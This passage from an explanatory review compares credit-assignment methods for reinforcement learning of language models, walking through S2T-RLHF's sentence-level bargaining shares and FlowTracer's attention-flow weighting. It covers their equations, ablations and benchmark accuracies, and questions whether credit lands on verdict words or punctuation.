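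Both methods thus remove most of the credit that a closing verdict attracts in correct responses and can move blame towards the answer in wrong ones, at least when a program checks the result. Zhai and colleagues leave rewards from language model judges to future work, though a confident "correct" is most likely to influence those rewards.

### Dividing the reward among sentences first

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide a response's reward among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They argue that human preferences are too noisy to support precise credit for single words. Their measure of a sentence's influence still holds the verdict fixed, so the method may help less with verdict words than one might expect.

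The method deletes one word from a sentence, keeps all the other sentences, and records how the reward changes, repeating this for up to three words per sentence. When it tests the sentence about dividing by 0.8, it therefore leaves "so this is correct" in place. It normally deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it can test "correct" but not the number 0.8.

From these tests they estimate an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence, and a procedure based on bargaining theory turns the vectors into shares. It looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

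$$u_i\,\beta_i=1,\qquad u_i=v_i\cdot\sum_j\beta_j v_j$$

and gives each sentence a share proportional to $u_i$. The aim is to prevent important sentences from losing out to a dominant one. But if one sentence's influence vector doubles in length, its $\beta_i$ halves, its $u_i$ doubles and every other $u_j$ stays the same. The bargaining therefore preserves a large difference in influence. In the toy scorer, deleting "correct" has about 17 times the effect of deleting a fact. If the sentences' influences are unrelated and each deletion changes its sentence's representation equally, the verdict sentence gets about 17 times the share of a factual one.

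The method limits the damage by capping the token weights and mixing them with equal credit. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, it won 51.5% of the time against Attention Based Credit and lost 38.0%. But giving every sentence an equal share did nearly as well as bargaining, winning 51.4% of comparisons with standard training, compared with 53.3% for the full method. Each training step also takes 81.5% longer than in standard training, mostly because of the deletion tests.

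Chen and colleagues don't report which sentences received the credit. The bias towards verdict words probably becomes a bias towards the sentences that contain them, which the caps weaken, but nobody has measured this.

### Tracing attention through the whole response

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* follows attention from the question through the response to the boxed answer, using a method called FlowTracer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that a later token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, averaged over the middle layers. The method first works backwards from the answer to compute $h(i)$, the total strength of all routes from token $i$ to the answer. It then rescales each link:

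$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer along links between tokens. It rescales the links out of each token to add up to one, so that no flow is lost in passages that lead nowhere. It then finds the 40% of tokens that carry the most flow and multiplies their advantages by 1.5.

This can help when a response repeats its answer. If all the attention runs from the decision to divide, through the first "100", to the boxed "100", each carries the full flow, so repeating the answer doesn't reduce the decision's credit. A closing phrase gets no flow if it comes after the boxed answer, but it can still carry some if it comes before, a case the experiments don't test.

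However, FlowTracer's high-flow tokens tend to be formatting, such as punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow.

These tokens do seem to affect the model's answers. In a test on school maths problems, the researchers cut off responses at random points, hid 20% of the earlier tokens from the model's attention and had it write the rest again. Hiding high-flow tokens changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow tokens. A full stop may well hold information about the sentence before it, as some of the attention studies suggested. The test shows that the model relies on what is stored at that position, but not that writing a full stop there was a good choice.

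Even so, rewarding the formatting worked. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B with short responses:

| Tokens with extra credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 |
| Random tokens | 37.2 |
| High-flow content words | 37.6 |
| High-flow punctuation and line breaks | 38.8 |
| All high-flow tokens | 39.4 |

Punctuation and line breaks alone produced about three quarters of the gain, which counts against the view that credit on surface cues is wasted. Where a step ends may matter more than it seems. The size of the flow was a poor guide to credit, though, since using it directly as a weight lowered accuracy to 28.7%. The paper reports no run with extra credit for randomly chosen punctuation and line breaks, so the gain may come from tracing the flow or just from giving more weight to the ends of sentences and lines.
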